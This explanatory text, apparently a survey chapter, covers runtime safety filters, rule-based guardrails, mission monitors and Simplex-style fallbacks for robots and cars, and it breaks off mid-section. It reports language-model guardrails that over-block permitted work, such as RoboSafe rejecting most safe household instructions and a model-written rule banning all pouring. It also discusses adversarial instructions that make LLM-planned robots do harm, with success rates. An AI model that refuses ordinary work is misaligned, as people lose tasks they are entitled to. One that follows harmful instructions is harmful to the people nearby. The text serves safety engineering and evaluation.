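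The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from stiffer M&M's bags. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image features carried over to the new bags but the predictions of how the bags would move did not. The method also needs examples of the failures it is meant to prevent. The training data included 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets, and collecting such examples would be hard to justify for a dangerous spill, such as boiling water.

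A new constraint normally requires a new filter. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with an image instead, such as a photograph of objects lying in a forbidden part of a table. A trained network measures how similar the current scene is to that image, and the filter keeps the similarity below a threshold. The method sets this threshold by conformal calibration on labelled pairs of images. The resulting guarantee covers the similarity measure but not the learned estimate of V, which can have its own errors.

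In simulation, AnySafe distinguished safe states from unsafe ones with a balanced accuracy of 0.942, compared with 0.965 for a filter trained for one fixed constraint. AnySafe's accuracy fell to 0.755 when it used the world model's own features to measure similarity. A Franka arm also replayed 30 recorded motions that swept objects towards forbidden areas. With AnySafe, the objects came too close in under 2 per cent of the recorded states. The method works only for constraint images like those in the world model's training data, and it needed labelled object positions.

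*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses a filter that takes the constraint as a written instruction instead. The arm still hit the obstacle it was supposed to avoid in 26 per cent of runs on a grasping task and 38 per cent on a wiping task. It touched harmless objects more often, in 74 and 56 per cent of runs respectively, so the filter did distinguish obstacles from harmless objects, but not reliably.

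A latent filter may also have to block safe actions. If the world model gives a safe scene and a dangerous one the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) groups similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one unsafe action, a filter that makes one decision per cell must block all ten to exclude the unsafe one. In the paper's navigation task, a filter using a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels blocked fewer safe actions than the two other designs tested.

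Learned filters can also help prevent ordinary collisions. In *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) trained one to estimate collision risk from recorded motions. It makes small corrections at moderate risk and hands over to a recovery policy at high risk. Over 100 episodes with a Panda arm, the collision rate fell from 70 per cent to zero, and the arm still reached every target. In a large maze, the rate fell only from 65 to 41 per cent.

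These filters usually don't take the task into account. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) tested a real robot hand on 4,800 goals that involved turning objects such as a wineglass, with and without a filter. The filter reduced drops but slightly lowered the success rate, as expected, because it has no information about the goal.

### Wrong dynamics and wrong distances

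All these guarantees depend on an accurate model of the machine. If a wet floor halves the warehouse robot's braking to 0.8 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.9 metres to stop from 1.2 metres per second. The predictive filter described above still uses the old braking rate and starts braking 0.88 metres from the obstacle, so the robot hits it. The barrier filter starts slowing the robot at 1.6 metres. The robot briefly exceeds the permitted speed, but it is back within the limit at 0.8 metres and keeps its minimum gap. A filter that intervenes early can therefore tolerate some model errors that would make a less restrictive filter fail.

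Learned models have the same weakness. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Existing latent filters failed to prevent a collision. One of them measures uncertainty by comparing several learned predictors, but they all made the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the latent state inferred from the next image. When the error grows, their filter checks a wider range of possible states and uses the lowest V among them. It intervened early enough to avoid the obstacle, but it can respond only after the model has made an observable error.

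Even with a perfect model of the machine, a filter can allow unsafe motion if its distance estimate is wrong. Suppose the filter in the earlier example estimates 1.2 metres, but the obstacle is 0.7 metres away. It still allows 0.8 metres per second, where only 0.3 is safe. With a reaction time of 0.25 seconds and its normal brakes, the robot needs 0.4 metres to stop from that speed. Even if someone corrected the estimate immediately, the robot would stop 0.3 metres from the obstacle, inside the minimum gap. If the estimate stays half a metre too long, the robot will still be moving at 0.1 metres per second when it touches the obstacle. Using the shortest distance in an uncertainty set prevents this, provided the set includes the true distance.

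In Agarwal's tests, the filter kept 82 per cent of its benefit when the obstacle moved 25 millimetres from the position the filter assumed, but only 28 per cent when it moved 50 millimetres. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model named the wrong object, so the filter protected that object instead.

### No permitted command, chattering and deadlock

Two constraints that are reasonable separately can together rule out every command. Suppose a robot is 0.7 metres from a shelf, and a person 0.6 metres behind it is walking towards it at 1 metre per second. With α = 1 and a minimum gap of 0.4 metres on both sides, the shelf constraint limits the robot's forward speed to 0.3 metres per second, but the person constraint requires at least 0.8. No speed satisfies both, so the quadratic program has no solution.

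Engineers have to decide beforehand what happens then. Agarwal's program records the event and executes the policy's original command, which removes the protection when the situation is most difficult. A better design could relax the less important constraint, here probably the distance to the shelf, or switch to a fallback.

Chattering is rapid switching between the policy and the filter. For example, the filter may take over near an obstacle and move the robot back slightly, after which the policy regains control and drives forward until the filter takes over again. The filter for the Skittles bag runs 15 times a second, so it could in principle switch that often. Engineers can reduce chattering by having the filter take over at one value of V and return control only at a clearly higher one.

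A barrier filter changes commands more gradually, but measurement noise can still make the motion jerky. A 5-centimetre jump in the measured distance changes the speed limit by 0.05 metres per second when α is 1 per second, and by 0.5 metres per second when α is 10 per second, the value in AEGIS.

In a deadlock, the robot satisfies every constraint but makes no progress. If an obstacle stands directly between the robot and its goal, the policy keeps commanding it to drive forward. The filter cuts the forward speed to zero at the minimum gap but adds no sideways motion to take the robot around the obstacle, because it only selects the permitted command closest to the policy's. A progress monitor can detect the standstill, but the planner then has to find another route.

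A stricter risk threshold can make a robot complete its task less often. Nakamura and colleagues also tested an earlier kind of learned filter on the block-lifting task. When they lowered its risk threshold from 0.1 to 0.05, the share of runs with a toppled block fell from 28 to 22 per cent, but the share that ended safely without lifting the block rose from 4 to 70 per cent.

### Commands the filter cannot read

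According to Or, a safety filter needs the action, state and constraints in a form it can evaluate. A barrier on distance needs a velocity or an acceleration, but a VLA model may output a small change in gripper position on a scale from −1 to 1. Agarwal and Hu et al. both multiply these numbers by a fixed factor to obtain velocities. If the factor is wrong, the filter calculates the wrong approach speed even when the policy's output and the obstacle's position are correct.

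The conversion can also leave out the elbow's position, since an arm with seven joints can move its gripper along the same path with its elbow in different places. Agarwal's filter receives only the gripper's intended motion, so it has to assume how the forearm will follow, and the simulated arm's controller may move the joints differently. A filter on joint commands would avoid this uncertainty, but it would have to run after the software that calculates them.

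A filter that checks an action chunk of ten motions all at once has to predict the robot's position before each motion. If it corrects the first motion, its predictions for the rest become wrong. Agarwal's filter avoids this by checking each motion against the robot's measured position just before the robot executes it.

A distance filter cannot check a command such as "open the drawer" because the command specifies no motion. Engineers can check the motions that carry out the command, but by then the robot may already be holding the handle. If the lower-level controller can supply the whole planned path, a predictive filter can check it for collisions before the arm moves.

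## Checking plans against meaning, place and permission

A robot can stay within every limit on force, speed and distance and still do something it should not do at all. *HazardArena* (2026) tested a Franka arm running π0 on safe and unsafe instructions that required similar motions, such as handing an object to a baby. After training only on the safe versions, the arm completed 46 per cent of the safe tasks and 40 per cent of the unsafe ones, which included mixing cleaning products. Adding refusals to the training cut the completion rate for unsafe tasks to 0.4 per cent without reducing success on the safe ones.

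An external check cannot make this distinction by measuring distances. Kim, Chen and colleagues use the term "decision safety" for what the check has to protect, and give the example of a soft toy that a robot must not put on a hot stove. The arm could set the toy down gently and well within its workspace, so the check has to take into account that the toy can burn and that the stove is on. Other checks depend on who is nearby, which zones and tasks the site allows, or whether the robot can still finish its mission. Guardrails usually express this knowledge as rules, which a person can write in advance or a language model can write when they are needed.

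### Rules written by hand

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small programming language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. Their rule against spills works like this:

- Trigger: the robot is about to pour.
- Check: the target is not on a list of things that may get wet.
- Response: stop.

Suppose someone tells a household robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The planner proposes five steps: find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop, pour. The first four don't trigger the rule on pouring. Before the fifth, the software checks the list of permitted targets, doesn't find "laptop" and ends the task. If the target is a houseplant, the same five steps go ahead. A rule can also require a person to confirm the action, substitute a prepared action, or have the language model reconsider.

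Because the list contains permitted targets, the rule also stops the robot from pouring onto objects nobody thought of, which a list of forbidden targets would allow. However, the robot won't fill a new vase until someone adds vases to the list.

Twelve rules covered 250 hazardous household instructions, and the pouring rule alone covered 96. In the developers' simulated tests, the rules prevented every hazard in ten categories, while completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Evaluating the conditions took about a thousandth of a second, in runs averaging almost ten seconds. Rules in the same language also kept a simulated car within the law in all eight scenarios, for instance by increasing its following distance when the vehicle ahead was within 10 metres.

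The developers wrote the household rules from descriptions of the benchmark's hazards, so their result shows that the language can express the necessary rules, but not that a team would think of them all beforehand.

### General rules translated for each scene

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which starts from much broader rules. The main tests used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. The designer also supplies a description of the commands the robot accepts.

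While the robot runs, mapping software maintains a graph of the regions it can drive to and the objects it can reach from each one. A language model reads the graph, works through the general rules one at a time, and writes specific constraints for this place. This model is separate from the planner and never receives the user's request, so an adversarial instruction (one meant to make the robot do harm) cannot directly influence it.

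The constraints are formulas in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". G means "always" and F means "at some point". If the map of a warehouse shows a chemical spill in aisle 4, the general rule about hazardous areas becomes

G(!goto(aisle_4))

The exclamation mark means "not", so no step of the plan may send the robot to aisle 4. This logical formula expresses a geofence, a boundary around a place the robot must not enter.

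RoboGuard checks a plan by converting the formula into a small state machine and feeding it the planned actions in order. For example, a plan might be to drive to aisle 2, then to aisle 4, and inspect a pallet there.

| Planned action | State after reading it |
|---|---|
| (start) | Satisfied |
| goto(aisle_2) | Satisfied |
| goto(aisle_4) | Violated |
| inspect(pallet_7) | Violated |

Once a plan breaks an "always" rule, no later action can repair the breach, so the state machine ends in the violated state. RoboGuard rejects the plan before the robot moves and returns one that satisfies the formula.

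Other rules depend on the order of actions. A robot may need to pass a fire exit but must not block it. The instructions to RoboGuard's language model suggest a pattern for this:

G(goto(exit) → F(!goto(exit)))

Whenever the robot goes to the exit, it must later do something else. A plan that ends with the drive to the exit therefore fails, but it would pass if the robot then continued to aisle 2.

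Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues prove that any plan RoboGuard releases satisfies its formulas, so its failures come from formulas that are wrong or missing. They tested it with a planner based on GPT-4o. In simulation, RoboGuard cut the rate of unsafe behaviour under the most effective adversarial instructions from 92.3 per cent of trials to 2.3 per cent, and still let all the safe tasks go ahead. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped every unsafe plan.

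Permissions vary from site to site, so the team also tested RoboGuard with other rules. For a disaster-response robot, they dropped the privacy rule, because the robot has to find people, and added a rule against obstructing first responders. For a construction-site robot, they kept the privacy rule but dropped the ban on hazardous areas, which the robot has to inspect. RoboGuard worked about as well with both sets of rules. Someone still has to decide what each site allows, and a rule copied from the wrong site could stop a rescue robot from looking for victims.

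### Conditions generated before each action

A robot may be able to turn on a microwave safely or not, depending on what is inside. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail that generates new conditions before each action. A vision-language model lists the visible objects and their relevant properties, such as whether they are sharp. It retrieves the three most relevant cases from a memory of earlier ones, then writes short conditions in Python. An ordinary Python interpreter checks these against the scene and blocks the action if any condition indicates a risk, such as a fork in the microwave.

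Other conditions cover hazards that develop over several steps. At the start of a task, the model might write that the robot must turn the stove off within two steps of turning it on. If the robot turns on the stove, picks up a knife and moves on to slicing an apple, the guardrail inserts "turn off the stove" into the plan and then lets the robot resume.

RoboSafe's developers tested it on three agents built on GPT-4o. The guardrail cut the share of hazardous instructions that the agents carried out from 84 to 5 per cent, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 96 to 89 per cent. On long tasks with timing requirements, the agents produced a safe plan 37 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent without a guardrail, and did far better than with the other guardrails tested.

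### Six guardrails in one household

Wang and colleagues compared six guardrails in the same simulated household, using 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones that they made adversarial. They used two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, as the planner, one at a time. They counted an unsafe episode as harmful only if the robot caused the harm in the simulation.

The comparison also included MADRA, in which several language-model agents debate the instruction, and two trained classifiers, EMBGuard and Llama Guard 3 Vision. The table shows the versions of these classifiers that read only the text of the instruction, before any planning.

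| Guardrail | Harm, GPT-4o planner | Harm, DeepSeek planner | Safe instructions blocked, DeepSeek planner | Guardrail's own time per safe episode, GPT-4o planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 41.9% | – | – |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 31.6% | 3.7% | 0.00 s |
| RoboGuard | 23.9% | 23.7% | 3.3% | 7.59 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 20.1% | 17.7% | 2.7% | Under 1 s |
| EMBGuard | 19.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% | Under 1 s |
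| MADRA | 13.4% | 24.6% | 5.7% | 9.72 s |
| RoboSafe | 5.75% | 15.1% | 74.9% | 22.81 s |

With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboSafe blocked 91 per cent of the safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11 per cent of the safe tasks, compared with 65 per cent without a guardrail. RoboSafe's low harm figure is therefore weak evidence in its favour, because any guardrail that blocks nearly every instruction will prevent most harm. AgentSpec blocked 3.4 per cent of the safe instructions and barely affected task completion, but three-quarters of the harm remained.

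Llama Guard looks like the best compromise in the table, and Wang and colleagues rank it first on the average of their five measures. However, the version in the table receives only the instruction, so it could not detect a fork in the microwave when someone asked the robot to heat some soup. The test favours Llama Guard because the unsafe instructions asked for something harmful, whereas many household accidents start with a reasonable request.

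RoboGuard's results here are much worse than the drop from 92.3 to 2.3 per cent that its developers reported, largely because the tests differ. The developers used ten phrasings each of seven harmful behaviours, such as driving into a person or entering a keep-out zone, and their three general rules cover these well. Their robot mostly drives around and inspects things, so closing a region usually prevents the harm. The household robot also pours liquids and switches on appliances, and the danger often comes from combining ordinary objects. The developers also counted an adversarial instruction as successful if it got the robot to adopt the harmful behaviour, whereas Wang and colleagues counted it only if the harm occurred in simulation. A poor planner often failed to cause that harm even without a guardrail, which helps explain the lower starting figure.

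The developers' result is therefore a reasonable guide for a patrol robot whose rules fit its job, and the household result is a better guide for a domestic robot. Part of the household result is hard to explain, though, because with GPT-4o, RoboGuard intervened in only 18 per cent of unsafe episodes, yet harm fell by 24 percentage points. Wang and colleagues credit its ability to send plans back for revision, but even if every intervention prevented harm, interventions would explain at most 18 of the 24 points. The rest may be due to variation between runs, or the count of interventions may leave out some of the revised plans.

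The other two developers' results were not reproduced elsewhere either. AgentSpec's developers reported no hazards on instructions from the same benchmark, but when RoboSafe's developers tested AgentSpec, their agents still carried out 66 per cent of the hazardous instructions. The most likely reason is that hand-written rules protect against the hazards their writers had in mind, and each team may have used different rules.

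RoboSafe's reversal is harder to explain, because its developers also used GPT-4o planners in the same simulator and saw the robot complete 89 per cent of safe tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the false blocks to oversensitive conditions but don't explain why the developers had so few. The reported delays also differ. The developers report 0.15 seconds for checking and executing an action, compared with 0.13 seconds without the guardrail. The extra 0.02 seconds is very little time for a large model to write new conditions, so their figure probably leaves out that step.

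### Turning hazards into limits on motion

Sometimes the robot can do what it was asked if it takes a different path. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) translate hazards into constraints that a barrier function can enforce. Their example is an arm carrying a cup of water across a table with a laptop on it.

The system builds a three-dimensional map of labelled objects from camera images. For each object, a language model then classifies which positions of the cup relative to it would be unsafe and whether the arm should move cautiously nearby. The model also outputs whether the gripper may rotate freely while holding the cup. In this case, the cup must stay upright and must not pass above the laptop, and the arm should move cautiously near the laptop.

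The software closes off the space above the laptop by copying the laptop's measured surface points to a height beyond the arm's reach and fitting a smooth shape around both sets of points. The barrier function treats the whole shape as forbidden, although most of it is empty air. To add caution, the software lowers the barrier constant α, which forces the arm to approach more slowly. When the arm carries a dry sponge instead, it may pass over the laptop.

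This works only if a safe path exists, and no path makes it safe to pour water onto the laptop. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore have a vision-language model first decide whether the task could cause irreversible harm and should be rejected. If the task passes, their system then maps the hazardous regions around objects and steers the arm away from them.

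Robots that drive can use the same approach for places that no map marks as closed. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that works from camera images. If there is a wet-floor sign, CORE's vision-language model marks the floor as safe but the area around the sign as unsafe. An ordinary obstacle filter would keep the robot from hitting the sign but let the robot drive through the puddle beside it. To apply the model's labels, software finds the sign in the image, enlarges its outline and uses depth measurements to project it onto a grid of the floor.

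Each grid cell has a count of safe and unsafe observations. A cell with three safe and seven unsafe observations has an estimated 0.3 probability of being safe, and the robot may enter only cells above a chosen threshold. CORE prevented nearly five times as many unsafe plans as methods that did not infer rules from the scene. Its guarantee assumes that it recognises a hazard before the robot enters the hazardous area, and the paper models missed detections to estimate how often this will fail.

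### Checking whether the mission can still succeed

A command can be safe and permitted on its own and still make the mission fail. Suppose a delivery robot has ten minutes of battery left. It needs three minutes to reach its next stop and then five more to reach the charger. A three-minute detour through an empty corridor breaks no rule, but the battery would run out a minute before the robot reached the charger.

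Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, describe a monitor that checks a car's commands against its mission, which consists of required checkpoints, a goal, restricted regions and a remaining fuel budget. Before the car executes a command, the monitor simulates several steps ahead. At every step it checks the usual physical margins and whether the car can still reach its checkpoints and goal within budget and without entering a restricted region. If any check fails, a fallback replaces the command, slowing the car and keeping it in its lane.

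They tested this in a driving simulator by corrupting the planner's commands so that the car would skip checkpoints, enter restricted regions or waste its budget. Over 108 runs for each method, the mission monitor raised the mission success rate from 0.44 to 0.73 and cut restricted-region violations from 0.31 to 0.15 per run. A Simplex system that monitored only physical safety detected none of the mission faults and left the success rate at 0.44. In a smaller test where a learned driving policy chose the commands, the monitor raised the success rate from 0.28 to 0.75.

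Missions succeeded more often when the monitor looked ahead. A monitor that checked the mission rules only against the car's current state detected faults in 41 per cent of runs, but usually too late to help, so the success rate stayed at 0.44. Simulating one step ahead gave a success rate of 0.52, and simulating four steps gave 0.72 with far fewer switches to the fallback. The four-step version also rejected 8 per cent of acceptable commands in runs without faults. In every run that still failed, the fallback had taken over but could not save the mission, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

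### How these checks fail

The check can't detect a missing rule, because it only tests the plan against the rules that were written. RoboGuard sometimes failed to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon, so it wrote no formula to keep the robot from fetching one for an attacker. Some rules also can't be expressed in the chosen language. A formula over actions such as "pour" can forbid pouring, but it cannot require the robot to pour slowly unless the robot has a separate command for that.

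Translating a rule into a formula can also change its meaning. The fire-exit formula above, for example, refers to the robot's actions and not to its position. A plan that drives to the exit and then inspects the door satisfies the formula, because inspecting doesn't count as going to the exit, but the robot is still in the way. When Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 model write driving rules, it turned a speed limit for fog and rain into one that applied only in the fast lane. Having a model reason step by step helps. In one set of RoboGuard's tests, removing that reasoning raised the rate of successful adversarial instructions from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent. A person who knows the site should still read the formulas, preferably alongside a few plans that the formulas should reject.

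Even a correct rule fails if the robot misidentifies what the rule applies to. Brunke and colleagues' system gives each object the closest label from a fixed list, so it could label an unusual electronic device as something waterproof. RoboGuard similarly depends on its map. In one trial, it imposed no constraint about people until the robot had found a person. That was early enough in the trial, but might not be if someone stepped out from behind a rack.

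Adding a camera image does not necessarily help. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, EMBGuard missed 33 per cent of unsafe episodes when given only the instruction, and 64 per cent when also given the robot's view. They suggest that the ordinary household scene in the image drew attention away from the danger in the text.

Vague rules tend to block too much. Given the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", o1 wrote a rule against all pouring, which would also block watering houseplants. Its collision rule made the car brake suddenly for anything within five metres, while the hand-written rule adjusted the following distance and allowed the car to overtake. Sudden braking can create a new hazard, since a car behind may not stop in time. People are also likely to switch off a guardrail that rejects most of their reasonable requests.

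A check's delay matters most once the robot is moving. In the 7.59 seconds that RoboGuard took per episode, the warehouse robot would travel 9 metres. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) describes a controller that does not wait for its vision-language model. The model takes 0.158 seconds to assess a scene, while a barrier filter runs every 0.0167 seconds using the latest assessment. The robot kept 0.4 metres farther from a person than from a harmless object in the same position. If the model is late, the filter still prevents collisions, but it may briefly give a person only the clearance meant for a harmless object.

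AgentSpec needs almost no computing time, but it checks each action only when the robot is about to perform it. In the laptop example, the rule stops the pour after the robot has filled the mug and carried it to the laptop, so the robot still needs a safe way to put the mug down.

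## Fallback: what replaces a rejected action

When a rule stops a household robot from pouring water onto a laptop, the robot is still holding a full mug, and its motors need another command. The fallback supplies that command. Engineers can choose from several kinds of fallback.

| Fallback | What the machine does | When it suits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Continues on the same path at a lower speed | The view is poor or a person is some way off | The path itself leads into danger |
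| Hold | Keeps its position with the motors powered | The robot is carrying something or waiting for an answer | It stays in someone's way, perhaps holding something hot |
| Retreat | Moves back to a place it recently found safe | An arm has come too close to a person | The way back is no longer clear |
| Replan | Requests another route or action from the planner | There is time, and another way exists | The planner repeats its error |
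| Protective stop | Stops automatically when a safety sensor trips, ready to resume later | A person enters a robot's work area | An arm stops while pressing on someone |
| Minimal risk condition | Ends the trip in a stable, stopped state | A driverless car cannot continue | The car stops in a bad place or hurts someone on the way there |

Dong and colleagues describe robot software that can continue, retry, replan, ask or stop after each check. While the software retries, replans or waits for an answer, the robot has to hold its position or slow down.

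Timing matters as much as the choice of fallback. Full braking works well 30 metres from an obstacle, but at 3 metres it may only make the crash less severe.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture combines an unverified controller, such as a learned policy, with a trusted backup controller and a decision module that determines when each is in control. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still uses Simplex as the runtime layer in its 2026 research agenda.

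The decision module relies on the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can still keep the machine within its constraints. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car speeding towards a wall two feet away. The car is already outside this set, although it has not hit anything yet.

In each cycle, a Simplex system works as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts which states the machine could reach before the backup has a chance to act.
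3. If all of these states are recoverable, the learned controller stays in charge. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, while the machine can still recover.
4. Once the backup has brought the machine well inside the recoverable set, the learned controller may resume.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, give an exact version of this rule and prove that it keeps the machine safe. Their decision module runs once every Δ seconds. With R as the recoverable set and H as a smaller set inside it, the rule is:

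learned controller in charge: switch if any state reachable within 2Δ lies outside R

backup in charge: hand back if the current state lies inside H

Engineers choose H so that a machine starting in H cannot leave R within 2Δ, whatever commands the learned controller issues. Proving this requires knowing the range of possible commands but nothing about the neural network that chooses them.

The warehouse robot shows why the module looks two periods ahead. Suppose the robot drives towards a shelf at its top speed of 1.2 metres per second, needs 0.45 metres to brake, and runs its decision module every 0.1 seconds. It covers 0.24 metres in two periods, so the module switches to the backup when the clearance is below 0.69 metres. At 0.70 metres the check passes. At the next check the clearance is 0.58 metres, and the module switches. If the backup takes another period to issue its first command,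 the robot starts braking with 0.46 metres left and stops 1 centimetre from the shelf. If the module looked only one period ahead, the check at 0.58 metres would pass and, with the same delay, the robot would hit the shelf.

Handing control back to the learned controller takes more room. If that controller can accelerate the robot at 1.6 metres per second squared, the robot could move 3.2 centimetres in 0.2 seconds and would need another 3.2 centimetres to stop. A robot standing 1 centimetre from the shelf is therefore outside H, and a backup that can only brake would leave it there permanently. Desai and colleagues require the backup to bring the machine into H eventually and keep it there for at least one period, so here the backup has to reverse the robot away from the shelf.

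Their proof also requires the backup to keep the machine inside R for as long as it runs. Engineers must establish this beforehand and also choose Δ and H. A long period forces the module to switch early, while a short period and a large H keep the learned controller in control more often but may cause more switching back and forth.

A machine can have several such modules. Desai and colleagues' surveillance drone has separate ones for its route planner, motion controller and battery, each with its own backup. When the battery runs low, for example, the drone abandons its patrol and lands.

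### Checking the backup while the machine runs

Proving in advance that a backup is safe is hard when the machine's dynamics are complicated. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids that proof by checking each backup plan during operation.

The learned controller proposes a command, and a backup planner builds a sequence of commands that starts with the proposed one and should end somewhere safe. A car might steer to the side of the road and stop. A drone might fly to the nearest emergency landing site. A group of fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, might fly in circles that never cross.

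The decision module then simulates the whole sequence. If the machine stays safe throughout and can remain in the final state indefinitely, the module stores the sequence and executes its first command, which the learned controller proposed. If the check fails or takes too long, the module discards the new sequence and executes the next command from the stored sequence. The machine therefore always has a checked plan, even if the backup planner crashes or produces a faulty plan.

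Mehmood and colleagues prove that this works whatever the two controllers output, as long as the machine starts with a safe plan and the decision module accepts only safe ones. In one simulation, neural networks steered 15 F-16s across a circle. The networks alone caused a collision, but with the decision module the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

Black-Box Simplex moves the difficult work from the design stage to the control loop. It has to simulate a full plan in every cycle, using an accurate model of the machine, whereas a verified backup needs only a quick test at run time. If the simulation is often late, the machine stays safe but keeps abandoning its task.

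A plan that ends with the car parked counts as permanently safe only if the model contains nothing that could make parking dangerous, such as a railway crossing or a fire engine that needs the lane.

### Choosing among several backups

Backups may differ in how many states they can recover from and how soon they return the machine to work. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) let a wheeled delivery robot, which must stay within 1 metre of its path, choose between two backups. Both steer it back to the path, one at a target speed of 1 metre per second and the other at 1.5. The slower one can recover from a larger set of states.

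Jäger and colleagues calculated the recoverable sets in advance for different path curvatures, which took about 100 minutes for each backup. During operation, the decision module predicts the state that would follow the learned controller's command. If either backup could recover from that state, the module allows the command and records which backup could. If neither could, the recorded backup takes over. It can pass control to the faster backup once the robot is within the faster backup's recoverable set. The learned controller resumes when the robot is well inside a region close to the path.

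In 1,000 simulated runs with deliberately reversed steering, the robot strayed an average of 0.44 metres before the pair of backups intervened, compared with 0.41 metres for the slower backup alone and 0.39 for the faster one. Recovery took 2.5 seconds with the pair, compared with 2.8 and 2.3 seconds with the single backups. The robot never left its 1-metre limit, although the module predicted only one control step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead.

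On the physical robot, one step was far too short. The table gives the largest distance from the path in tests with injected faults.

| Prediction time | Slower backup alone | Faster backup alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The mathematical model left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. A longer prediction made up for them, but the team found the right length by trial and error, so the original proof does not cover it. At 0.5 seconds, each backup alone kept the robot within its limit, but using both led to breaches in 3 of 43 interventions. These happened when the module switched directly to the faster backup during a recovery.

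The team then used a neural network trained on human driving to steer the robot along an urban test track, with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds. Over three runs, the robot needed about one brief intervention per run and stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. These results are encouraging, but three runs are too few to reveal a rare failure.

### Switching in time

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour) covers 7.5 metres for every half-second the fallback is delayed. Suppose an obstacle is 30 metres ahead and the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, which means it needs 18.75 metres to stop. If the fallback starts after half a second, the car stops 3.75 metres short of the obstacle, but if it starts after a full second, the car hits the obstacle at 6.7 metres per second.

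A good fallback cannot make up for a monitor that warns too late. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated car that a language model steers around obstacles. The car moves at a constant 10 metres per second, so it can only avoid a crash by steering. When one recovery policy steered for the whole run, the car reached its goal safely in 81.9 per cent of runs. When the language model steered and the recovery policy took over only after a monitor raised an alarm, the success rate was hardly better than the language model's alone. The monitor had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, so by the time it raised an alarm, the recovery policy often could not prevent one.

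Their own guardrail, ReGuard, learns the monitor and the fallback together. It applies the reachability method from the section on physical limits to written descriptions of the scene. For each steering option, a small language model estimates how close the car will come to failure if it steers as safely as possible afterwards. If the proposed option would lead to a crash, ReGuard substitutes the option with the best estimate. ReGuard achieved the highest success rate with all three language models that the team put in charge of driving.

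ReGuard's fallback steered the car safely to the goal in 77.3 per cent of runs when it was in control throughout, compared with 85.2 per cent for a version that received the car's exact position. However, the monitor flagged only 56 per cent of the actions from which the fallback later failed to recover. A learned fallback may therefore be useful where engineers cannot write one by hand, but it does not provide the assurance that Simplex requires of a backup.

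Pandya and colleagues also tested a guardrail that simply stopped when it detected danger. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the car could crash, whereas a real car would have kept moving.

### Keeping options open while a slow model decides

A language model can judge situations that no engineer wrote a rule for, but it may take seconds to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that keeps several fallbacks available during the wait.

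AESOP uses a small, fast model to detect anomalies and a larger language model to choose the response. The small model turns a description of the current scene into a list of numbers and compares it with lists from earlier, uneventful operation. If none is similar, the system treats the scene as an anomaly. This check runs 20 times a second on a computer small enough for the robot to carry. When it finds an anomaly, the larger model decides whether the robot can continue or should go to one of several recovery regions that engineers have defined. For a delivery drone about to land on a pad covered with burning debris, one region might be a nearby field.

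Meanwhile, the controller assumes that the answer will take at most K control steps. For that period, it plans a path that leaves the robot able to reach each recovery region or continue its original task. Suppose a drone is 15 metres above the pad, must be at least 10 metres up to reach the field, and may have to wait 4 seconds for an answer. If it keeps descending at 2 metres per second, it will be at 7 metres when the answer arrives, too low to reach the field. The controller must therefore limit the descent to 1.25 metres per second until the model's answer arrives.

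This is better than stopping for every anomaly, since many turn out to be harmless. But the guarantee depends on K. If the drone queries a remote model and the network is slower than in testing, the answer may arrive after one of the options is no longer available. The language model can also choose the wrong region, and it can choose only from the regions the engineers supplied.

### Stop categories and balancing robots

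The electrical safety standard for factory machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories, which differ in when the motors lose power.

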